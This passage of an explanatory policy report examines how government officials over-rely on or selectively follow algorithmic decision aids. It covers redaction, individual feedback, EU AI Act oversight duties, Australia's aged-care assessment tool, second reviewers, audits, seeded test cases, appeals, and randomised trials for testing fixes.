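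The researchers also estimated how well someone could guess race from a perfectly redacted report. They had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, and calculated how often those clues would identify the right person from two suspects in the same county, one white and one not.

| Information available | Right guesses |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report without the details that the law bans | 70% |
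| Report that also lacks locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 63% |
| Mainly the alleged offence and the county's population | 53% |

Removing only what the law requires leaves a fairly good chance of guessing correctly. The program's extra redactions remove about 43% of the remaining advantage over the last row. These figures come from a language model's ratings, and an experienced local prosecutor may notice different clues.

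Removing every clue to a person's group would also remove evidence. A victim's exact words may reveal her dialect, for instance, but the prosecutor needs to know what she said. Walia and colleagues also warn that if most suspects in a county come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every anonymous suspect does too, and treat all of them more harshly. This would close the gap between groups but make the decisions worse.

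Some offices don't redact the cases in which prosecutors most need the hidden facts. Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021) reports that Yolo County, in California, excluded homicides, sex crimes and domestic violence from its redaction programme because a suspect's criminal history often matters in them. These cases also involve some of the most serious decisions a prosecutor makes. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026) covers a ruling that the county more often brought allegations carrying a possible sentence of death or life without parole against Black murder defendants than against comparable defendants of other races. Prosecutors had brought them against six of 13 Black defendants and five of 19 white defendants. The prosecution disputed the finding, and the numbers are small enough that the raw difference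 could be due to chance. Because the programme excluded these cases, the ruling doesn't show that redaction failed, but it does show how much an exclusion can matter.

Better evidence on redaction may come soon. Walia and colleagues have recently finished a randomised trial of how redaction affects charging decisions, but their paper does not report the results. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a plan to run such a trial with up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in three states.

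A benefits office could use the same two-stage procedure for part of a claim. An official doesn't need a claimant's name or nationality to decide whether a payslip explains a £340 difference, so she could record her answer before seeing either. But she may need to know his immigration status to decide whether he is entitled to the benefit. She may also need to know whether he is disabled to judge why he missed an appointment. Either fact could reveal that he belongs to a group she distrusts. Redaction also can't help much if she has already spoken to him on the phone.

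### Would officials change if they saw their own figures?

When officials need to know who the claimant is, the office could instead show each official how often she overrides the aid for different groups, a pattern she can't see from single claims. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the Italian and German experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. However, the experiment did not test this.

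The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* describes a planned randomised trial with about 50 bail judges in four Texas counties. Every month or two, judges in the treatment group would receive an email with individual feedback, personal tips and a link to public reports on their decisions. The researchers would track whether the judges opened the material, and use court records to measure the judges' decisions and whether released defendants later committed misconduct.

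That design would test something close to what a benefits office might do, but it combines private feedback with a reminder that the public can see the results. If judges changed their decisions, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something about themselves or were worried about their reputations. With only about 50 judges, the trial could also miss a modest effect.

In feedback to individual officials, gaps caused by chance can easily look like bias. If an official follows 70% of adverse flags for both groups in the long run, a report covering 100 flags on each group has about a one in eight chance of showing a gap of at least 10 percentage points. In an office with 80 such officials, about ten would receive a report that seemed to show a bias they did not have. For a margin of error of 5 points, a report would need to cover about 650 flags on each group, which could take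 years if one group is small.

The office could start with feedback for whole teams, which accumulate enough cases sooner, and show individuals their own figures only with the margin of error. But team averages can hide opposite biases, like those of the German and Italian professionals. Seeding the caseload with matched claims that differ only in the claimant's name would help, because the office could then rule out other differences between the claims as the explanation for the gap. Discussing two such claims would also give an official something more specific to learn from than a percentage.

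### Is awareness enough?

A public scandal or a general warning takes less work than individual feedback, but officials learn from it only that bias exists, not whether they are biased themselves. They may conclude that their colleagues need to change, because people tend to think they are less biased than average, as the risk analysts in the debiasing experiment did.

The Italian and German professionals were warned that the generic system might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as the fair one. The warning may have had some effect, but the experiment couldn't detect it because everyone who used the generic system received the warning. Even so, the warning wasn't enough, because these users still came to favour men.

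The childcare benefits scandal may have influenced Dutch civil servants more because they saw what had happened to real families. They treated the teacher with a Moroccan surname more favourably than an otherwise identical colleague, so if the scandal explains their leniency, it did more than remove a bias against her.

Such over-correction can harm claimants in a benefits office, even though they keep their payments at first. Suppose the aid flags 100 foreign claimants as overpaid and is right about 80 of them. An official determined not to repeat the scandal overrides 60 of the flags, including all 20 wrong ones. Nobody loses money because of a wrong flag, but 40 claimants go on receiving more than they are owed. If the office later reclaims the overpayments, those claimants may face a much larger debt than if the official had accepted the flags.

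## What can rules and procedures of the institution do?

An official who demands extra proof from one group, or overrides too many flags after a scandal, may not notice. Her institution can decide in advance who may overrule the decision aid, when to stop using it and who checks the results. Most lawmakers have chosen a simpler rule that requires a person to review the system's output. In the United States, Spatola finds this default in both the White House's AI policy framework and new state legislation.

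### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the organisation that develops a system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk.

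These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 on AI literacy required providers and deployers to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training. A public body would need to check the amended wording to know whether Article 4 still imposes a duty on it. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires trained overseers.

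Making officials aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since general warnings can make them more suspicious without making them more discerning. In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the European AI Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long human oversight should last.

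Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Even if an official makes every decision in a benefits office, the office's compliance may therefore depend on how much its officials defer to the aid, which it can't know without measuring their decisions.

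Regulators have also tried to define what a human reviewer must contribute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. An official who confirms a flag after checking only the tax record would not meet this standard if the payslip was also relevant.

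Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels of impact, and its 2021 version required a person to make the final decision at the top two levels. Australia's current rules for home care funding, by contrast, prevent the human assessor from changing the algorithm's result.

### Can people do what these laws expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He found that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

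In the earlier office with 1,000 recommendations, for example, the aid was wrong 200 times and officials caught 60 of those mistakes. A manager could truthfully say that a person reviewed every claim, although 140 wrong recommendations still became decisions. If she had approved an aid with a 20% error rate because she expected officials to correct its mistakes, their review would have caught less than a third of them.

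In *Automation bias in public administration*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that the law can't neatly separate "fully automated" decisions from "human" ones, and they use the evidence on automation bias to question the law's assumptions about human oversight. An official who confirms every flag in ten seconds is as much a human in the loop as one who reads every document, but adds little to the decision.

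The evidence on officials is more mixed than Green's first flaw suggests. Dutch civil servants rarely followed a score when it contradicted written evidence, and Allegheny's hotline workers overrode 43% of the flags that a software fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. Officials can therefore sometimes catch mistakes, but Green's second flaw still applies whenever an agency relies on them to do so without finding out whether they do.

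An institution may also blame an official for failures that she had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. In Cummings's "moral buffer", by contrast, the official treats the decision as the machine's. Both could happen in one office if officials think the model is responsible while managers think the officials are.

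### What conditions does oversight need?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report on this problem, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report does not represent the EDPS's official policy. It adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the overseer a way to intervene and override its decisions.
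- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate them.
- She is able to use her own judgement and override them when appropriate.
- Her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to reach fair decisions and prevent harm.

An office can have human reviewers and still fail to oversee an algorithm properly. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

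In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. According to the EDPS, internal policies and performance targets had rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Changing the software's interface would not have removed that incentive.

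The four conditions help to find out why oversight fails, but an office can meet all of them and still have a high over-reliance rate. The participants in the meal experiment could see the photograph and reject the suggestion, and they presumably wanted the right answer. Yet they followed 48% of the wrong suggestions even with cognitive forcing. The EDPS report recognises part of this problem when it calls for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors.

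Green proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency must then open that justification to public review and obtain democratic approval for it before adopting the system.

The agency should bear the burden of proof because it chooses the tool and controls the conditions under which officials use it, while a claimant can't run an experiment on the reviewers. But requiring tests before adoption would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, and a small council might not have enough cases or expertise to run them. Several councils using the same tool could share a trial, although the result would apply to all of them only if their workloads and procedures were similar.

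It is also unclear how good the oversight would have to be. Catching 60% of an aid's mistakes might be excellent if the aid rarely erred but unacceptable if it often stopped people's income. The agency should therefore compare the final decisions with those its officials would have made without the aid. Approval would also need an expiry date, because officials may check less carefully after a year than during the trial.

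### Which procedures could an office use?

An office that has to supervise an aid can choose among several procedures. The table shows what each might do, who would have to introduce or carry it out, and whether anyone has measured its effect on these biases.

| Procedure | Bias it addresses | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Allows officials to correct wrong advice, but also to treat groups differently | Lawmakers and managers | Less consistent decisions | Studies have observed overrides but not compared them with a ban |
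| Second reviewer | Automation bias, and selective adherence if the reviewers' prejudices differ | Managers | Up to twice the review time | Flight crews did no better than individuals |
| Random audit | Detects both | Auditors | Skilled staff time | Benefit assumed |
| Override log | Can reveal signs of both | Officials and managers | Recording and analysis | Benefit assumed |
| Seeded cases | Automation bias, and selective adherence if the cases are matched | Managers and test designers | Making realistic files | Airports use them, but the benefit for officials is assumed |
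| Appeals | Correct individual errors from either bias | Claimants and appeal bodies | Delay and effort | Benefit assumed |
| Withdrawal | Ends bias in using the advice, but not officials' own prejudice | Senior managers or lawmakers | Loss of correct advice | Depends on how officials decide without the aid |

### Does the official have real power to override?

Under Australia's disputed Integrated Assessment Tool, a human assessor contributes information but can't change the decision. The assessor collects details about an older person who wants government-funded care at home, and two algorithms then set the level of funding and the person's priority in the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national auditor (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the health department insists that it is not AI. A law that covered only AI might therefore miss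 such a tool, even though it matters just as much as an AI tool would to the person waiting for care.

The assessors used to have more discretion. HelloCare (2025) reports that official guidance from May 2025 explicitly allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports from a Senate hearing that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove this power, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Aged Care Guide, senators also learned that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it was introduced.

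In February 2026 the minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports. Assessors did still supply the input, but critics were objecting to the result. In July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, senators voted to restore human overrides. The bill would let a qualified assessor change the result if it is wrong in her clinical judgement, and would require the decision notice to explain how the tool was used.

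The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published his report on 26 October. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his conclusion that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He made ten recommendations, including changing the law to allow overrides. A Senate committee has since called for that change to be made immediately, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. These calls suggest the bill has not become law.

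The government has offered other ways to correct mistakes. Assessors can refer a result to the department under a procedure announced in July, but UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman doubted this was enough. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The government has also promised an independent review of how assessments work, due for release in the first half of 2027.

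Assessors who can't override the tool can't show automation bias or selective adherence in the final decision, because they don't make it. This is the best argument for the Australian rule. If assessors favoured people who spoke confidently or resembled their own parents, restoring overrides would let that favouritism affect the result. The danger is real, since the Kentucky judges overrode low risk scores more often for black defendants.

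But a ban on overrides may only move discretion to an earlier step. An assessor who thinks a person needs more help could describe symptoms more severely until the tool gives the result she wants. The department has also introduced a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics regard this as a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The function is a sensible way to correct real mistakes in the data. But if assessors used it to change the result, their disagreement with the algorithm would look like a change in the facts, and nobody could count the overrides.

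We don't know how often the tool is wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman's investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. So the effect of letting assessors override the tool again is uncertain. It would also depend on the assessors, and the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all of them held the required clinical qualifications. A trial could let some qualified assessors override the tool if they record their reasons, and have independent clinicians judge the cases where the assessors and the tool disagreed.

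A legal power to override achieves little if officials are afraid to use it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends stating the power in the job description. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system without risking punishment if she suspects a general fault. An official who notices that the model counts travel costs as earnings could then protect every affected claimant, instead of only those whose files she receives.

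### Are two reviewers better than one?

Asking a second official to check a decision may not reduce automation bias. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

A second reviewer helps only if she notices mistakes that her colleague misses, which she won't do if both defer to the same flag. She may also check less carefully because she trusts her colleague to have checked. Those crews worked together, so their results may not apply to officials who decide separately.

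Using independent reviewers doesn't guarantee much improvement, because the result also depends on how the office resolves their disagreements. In the earlier example, each official accepts 70% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of correct ones. Suppose two such officials judge every claim and their mistakes are completely independent. The table compares two rules. Under one, the office rejects the advice if either official objects. Under the other, it sends disagreements to a third person, who is right 80% of the time.

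| | One official | Two, and either can reject | Two, and a third settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | 140 | 98 | 115 |
| Correct advice rejected (of 800) | 40 | 78 | 17 |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 820 | 824 | 868 |
| Individual reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,160 |

If either of two officials can reject the advice, the office catches 42 more mistakes than with one official but discards 38 more correct recommendations, so it doubles its work for four more right decisions. If a third person reviews the 160 claims on which the two officials disagree, the office makes 48 more right decisions than with one official. At 20 minutes per review, the extra reviews take about 387 hours, or about eight hours for each additional right decision. The benefit would shrink if the officials made the same mistakes, and disappear if they always agreed.

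The EDPS report describes two kinds of second review. In a sequential review, the second official sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, each official decides without knowing what the other thinks. Parallel review seems better suited to reducing automation bias, especially if the second official doesn't see the flag either. It would take too long for every claim, but the EDPS recommends independent review for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, which would include stopping someone's only income.

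Independent reviewers could also reduce selective adherence if they had different prejudices, or if one of them saw a redacted file. If both distrusted the same group, they would agree because of that shared prejudice. In the child-protection trial described earlier, the risk score improved equity more in larger teams, but the trial did not compare individual reviewers with pairs.

### What can audits and override logs find?

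In an audit, someone rechecks a sample of completed decisions. If the office audits a random 100 of its 1,000 decisions, it should expect to find about 14 wrong recommendations that officials accepted and four correct ones that they rejected. If it instead audits the 100 decisions in which officials overrode the aid, it will find all 40 of the correct recommendations that they rejected, but none of the 140 wrong ones that they accepted. An office worried about automation bias therefore has to sample decisions in which the official agreed with the aid.

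At 30 minutes each, the 100 audits would take 50 hours. They would correct about 18 mistakes and leave roughly 162 others in place, so they are mainly useful for revealing the general pattern. EDPS similarly notes that the harm may already have happened by the time decisions are sampled, and that people outside the sample get no correction. An office that finds eight wrong decisions with the same cause should search for similar claims outside the sample.

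The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. A fixed percentage may include too few cases from a small group to compare it with others. If a group accounts for 500 of 10,000 decisions, a 10% sample contains only about 50 of its cases. The office could instead audit 250 of the group's cases and 750 of the rest, which is still 1,000 audits in total, and then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

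An auditor who works for the manager responsible for the aid may hesitate to report that it is failing. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS report summarises, recommends limited terms or rotation for people in supervisory roles. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" because it builds in checks on overseers, who can also be mistaken or biased. Like the expert panel described earlier, an auditor should judge the file before seeing the flag.

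Override logs are cheaper than audits but less informative. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgments were. But nobody can tell from an override rate alone whether officers deferred to the system or independently agreed with it.

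The reasons officials log for overriding the model may be more useful than the override rate. If officials cite reimbursed travel costs in 30 overrides in a month, the office has probably found a fault in the model. Fixing it would help more than training officials to keep overriding the same flag. Comparing overrides across groups can also suggest that officials follow the model more often for some groups than for others.

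Managers should avoid giving staff a target for overrides, because an official who is two short at the end of the month could meet it by rejecting two correct flags. The log of overrides can also embarrass managers. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention should not go into use until its faults are fixed. This is reasonable, but it gives a manager who wants to keep the system a reason to discourage overrides, as some did in Poland. The people who analyse the log should therefore report to someone who didn't choose the system.

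### Could an office test its staff with planted mistakes?

People watching a reliable system become less alert because they seldom see a problem. Airport screeners face the same difficulty because almost every bag is harmless. Threat Image Projection inserts realistic fake weapons and other threats into their X-ray images. Screeners don't know when one will appear and learn at once whether they caught it.

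A benefits office could mix test claims into its caseload, some with wrong flags and some with correct ones. After an official decided a test claim, the screen would show that it was a test and display the payslip that settled it. This would give officials practice and measure how often each one over-relies or under-relies on the flags. The office could also look for selective adherence by including matched claims with different names.

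Suppose an official decides 8,800 claims a year and one in every 100 is a test, with equal numbers of wrong and correct flags. Her 88 tests take about nine hours at six minutes each. If she accepts half of the 44 wrong flags, the margin of error on her over-reliance rate is about 15 percentage points. For a team of 20, the margin falls to roughly three points if the tests are treated as independent, though it would be wider in practice. The results are therefore better for judging the team's procedures than for ranking its members.

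A believable test claim is harder to create than a test X-ray with a picture of a knife added, because it needs a payslip, a tax record, earlier letters and perhaps notes of a phone call. If officials recognise the invented files, they may check those carefully and ignore the others. The office also has to prevent the tests from generating letters or payments, and account for the time the tests take from real claimants. The EDPS checklist allows such tests only when they don't harm individuals or interfere with the operators' work.

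EDPS expects seeded cases to maintain attention and encourage learning, but doesn't report how many more threats screeners found because of them. Even good results from airports might not transfer to benefits decisions. A screener looks for a dangerous object in one image and gets the answer immediately, while a benefits official has to find several documents and decide how they fit together. As in training, too many seeded mistakes could also make the official distrust correct flags.

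### Do appeals catch the remaining mistakes?

An appeal lets the claimant point to evidence that the official missed. She knows that the £340 was repaid travel costs and has more reason than anyone else to find the payslip. Appeals are therefore useful when the contrary evidence never reached the file, because even a careful official would not have seen it.

But many people don't appeal. If an office wrongly stopped 140 payments and a fifth of those claimants appealed, it would receive 28 appeals. Even if 25 of them succeeded, 115 people would still lose money they were owed. A manager who saw only 25 successful appeals could think the aid was working well. Managers also learn almost nothing from appeals about wrong advice to continue a payment, because a claimant who receives too much has little reason to complain.

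Appeals can also give a misleading picture of unequal treatment. Suppose an office wrongly stops 70 payments in each of two groups, but 30% of group A appeal and only 10% of group B. The office would receive 21 appeals from A and seven from B, and might conclude that A had suffered three times as many mistakes. People who speak the official language poorly or fear losing other benefits may be less likely to appeal, even if officials have treated them worse.

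An appeal works only if the reviewer is allowed to reach a different result. If she sees the same flag and assumes that the first official checked it, she could repeat the mistake. If the rules bind her to the algorithm's result, she can correct the data but not a fault in the algorithm. The office should give the claimant a plain explanation of the flag and the documents it was based on, and the reviewer should record whether the error came from the data, the model or the official. The EDPS recommends feeding this information back into the system, so that one successful appeal can prevent the same mistake for others.

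### When should an office stop using the aid?

Some systems are too inaccurate or unfair for human review to correct. The EDPS argues that oversight cannot fully repair a system with inherent flaws, and that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. Whether to use a lawful but unreliable decision aid depends on what would happen without it.

In the worked example, officials using the aid get 820 of 1,000 decisions right. If they would get 850 right on their own, the aid is making decisions worse and the office should withdraw or repair it. If they would get only 780 right, withdrawing the aid would cause more mistakes, although the office might still choose to withdraw it if the mistakes officials make with it were more harmful. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the system, which would supply this comparison and show whether they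 could still do the job.

Withdrawing the aid removes automation bias because there is no advice to follow, but officials may still treat groups unequally. In the child-protection trial, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates when they had no risk score. An office that withdraws an aid because officials follow it selectively should therefore keep comparing their decisions across groups.

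The office may not need to withdraw the whole aid. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 80 of those mistakes are among the 100 recommendations that come from one type of flag. Switching off that flag would remove 40% of the aid's mistakes and lose only 20 of its 800 correct recommendations. The office would have to check the affected claims another way, but officials could keep using the rest of the aid.

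Before introducing an aid, managers should decide what error rate or gap between groups would make them suspend it, and who can suspend it. Once they have cut staff to match the expected savings, they may tolerate a bad aid because they can no longer process claims without it. Keeping enough trained officials to work without the aid reduces those savings, so managers should include that cost in the original business case.

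## How should a government body test a fix?

Once managers have decided what error rate they will tolerate, they need to find out whether a new screen, a training course or a duty to give reasons would keep errors below that rate. Most experiments on these fixes didn't involve officials, so an office has to test them on its own staff, and what it can learn depends on the kind of test it chooses.

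### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette experiment | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the decision | People may give the answers that look best |
| Simulation with closed case files | Whether officials find the evidence in a realistic file | Nothing depends on the decision |
| Field trial | Whether the fix changes decisions at work | The fix may affect the comparison group too (spillover) |
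| Before-and-after comparison | What changed after the office introduced the fix | Something else may have caused the change |

A vignette experiment is cheap and gives researchers full control over the details. They can show two officials the same claim under different names, which they can't do with real claims. But officials may answer carefully to avoid seeming prejudiced, and, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge, the conditions of real decisions are hard to recreate in a survey.

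Officials can test a fix by deciding closed claims again on a test copy of the office's software. They search through the same kinds of letters and payslips as in their usual work, so the office can see whether a new screen helps them find the right document. However, they may be less careful because they know that nobody will lose money, or more careful because someone is watching. The test claims may also be harder than ordinary ones, because an office is most likely to know the right answer for claims that went to appeal or a full investigation.

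A before-and-after comparison uses real decisions and needs little preparation. Suppose officials accept 70% of wrong flags before a training course and 55% afterwards. If the agency also simplified its rules on earnings that month, either change could explain the fall. A second office that received the new rules but no training would help separate the two effects. If its rate fell from 70% to 60%, the training probably accounts for about five of the 15 points, provided the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the training.

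Only a field trial with random assignment deals with this problem directly, because chance decides who gets the fix. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the four methods. An office could first use closed files to discard screens that confuse people, then run a field trial only on the one or two fixes it might adopt.

### Scores for every second case

A field trial can be simple to run. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested whether a risk assessment changes pretrial release decisions. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the person's risk scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided without them in odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the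 clerk knew which number came next.

The preliminary results cover 1,891 people from the first year of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months. When the scores were available, the judge released 74.4% of people on a signed promise to return, with no payment, compared with 74.8% when they were not. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus four percentage points, so the scores had at most a modest effect on this choice overall. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, and little sign that they changed racial differences.

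Only one judge took part, so the trial measured that judge's response fairly precisely, but another judge might have ignored all the scores or followed every one.

### Cases, officials or offices?

Assigning cases at random, as Dane County did, is efficient because each official serves as her own comparison. If she is stricter than her colleagues, she is strict with both groups of cases. This works only if her experience with one case doesn't affect how she decides the next.

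Raji and Liu argue that it often does. In one of their models, an official responds more to advice the more often she sees it. Suppose that following every recommendation would lead her to stop 30 more payments per 100 claims than she would on her own. She follows advice she disagrees with 40% of the time when half of her claims come with advice, and 60% of the time when all of them do. A trial that gave her advice on a random half of her claims would find that it adds 12 stopped payments per 100 (40% of 30). If the office then introduced the aid for every claim, it would add 18 (60% of 30).

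In another of their models, an official can act on only a limited number of warnings, so she responds less as she sees more of them. A trial that shows her advice on half of her claims would instead overstate the effect of showing it on all of them.

These results are theoretical, and Raji and Liu illustrate them by simulating different judges with the Dane County data. In the simulations, changing how the advice was spread across judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. Nobody knows how strongly the actual judge responded to seeing scores half of the time. Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found none, but their test rearranged which cases had scores while always leaving about half of them with scores, so it couldn't show what would have happened if the judge had seen scores every time.

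A fix can spill over in the same way to decisions made without it. If a new screen makes an official open the payslip on half of her claims, she may start opening it on the others. Both sets of decisions would then improve, and comparing them would make the screen look useless.

An office can avoid this by randomising officials, so that each has the fix on every claim or on none. Colleagues still talk, though, and officials without the fix can pick up tips from those who were trained. Randomising teams or whole offices reduces that problem but leaves fewer units to compare. If an agency has only six offices and gives the fix to three, one unusually good manager could decide the result.

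*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomised both officials and cases. The trial covered 95 analysts who handled 1,405 cases against companies. An algorithm chose which analyst should handle a case, but gave no advice on how to decide it. Randomly selected analysts received their cases from the algorithm, and the others received theirs from managers. Separately, the researchers randomly selected cases on which to display a suggested completion date.

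Analysts finished about 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time when the algorithm assigned them than when managers did. The average completion rate was 40%. The evidence is fairly weak (p = .07), and the estimate falls to 4.3 points and is not statistically significant without adjustment for differences between analysts and cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm didn't do.

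The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, though the evidence was again weak. Randomising cases can also mislead, because an analyst might finish a dated case early by putting off an undated one. This creates a difference between the two even though the analyst hasn't finished any more work. The researchers found signs that this explained part of the effect, but they couldn't rule out a real gain in output.

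There was another kind of spillover between the groups. Managers had fewer analysts to assign cases to than usual, so they may have matched cases to analysts more carefully than they could with a full staff. That would exaggerate the managers' advantage over the algorithm. A benefits office could similarly overestimate how well supervisors' checks work if its best supervisors had to check only the small group of officials in a trial.

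The Peruvian trial also shows that offices don't always keep to the plan. The agency dropped some lists of cases after the random assignment and moved about 6% of the remaining cases to different analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León's main analysis is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later. Officials who abandon a fix are probably different from those who keep using it, so leaving them out would make the groups unequal.

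### What happens after the first week?

A fix can work well at first and then lose its effect, or cause trouble until people learn to use it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that separates these effects. Some officials have the algorithm's help throughout the trial, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some stop. They developed the design to test algorithmic advice, but an office could also use it to test a fix.

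Suppose an office tests a new screen this way and measures how many wrong flags each group rejects in the sixth month:

| Officials' experience of the new screen | Wrong flags rejected |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 30% |
| Started using it this month | 55% |
| Have used it for six months | 40% |
| Used it for five months, then lost it | 35% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 25 percentage points, the difference between new users and people who have never used the screen. Experienced users do 15 points worse than new ones, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The office could therefore expect an overall gain of 10 points after six months of full use. A one-week trial would have shown a gain more than twice as large.

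The last group shows what officials learn or forget from using the screen. Their rejection rate for wrong flags is 5 points higher than that of officials who never had the screen, so they seem to have kept some of the habit of checking. If they had done worse, the office would have reason to worry that the screen had weakened their skills.

This design needs more officials to measure the overall effect as well as a trial in which nobody switches, because those who start or stop using the tool partway through contribute less to the comparison between permanent users and non-users. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a trial with few decision-makers may do better to give some of them the tool throughout and the others no tool. An office that does this can still measure the results more than once.

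Evidence from Virginia suggests that long follow-up matters. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges there used risk scores less over time. An evaluation in the first few months would have missed this decline.

### Is it ethical to test on real claims?

It is usually acceptable to give a fix to only some officials if nobody knows whether it works. Claimants in the control group get the service they would have received anyway, while the others might benefit or might wait longer for a decision. But it would be wrong to put false flags on real claims to see whether officials notice, because some people would lose money through an error the office deliberately introduced.

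This seems to rule out some important experiments. To measure how much a score influences officials, researchers would like to show them a high score for some people and a low one for others, regardless of merit. Lee and colleagues did something similar at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different records of past admissions. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Because the models were about equally accurate, no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse.

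Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .21). Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The scores also differed by only one or two points in about seven out of ten disagreements, so the test was a mild one.

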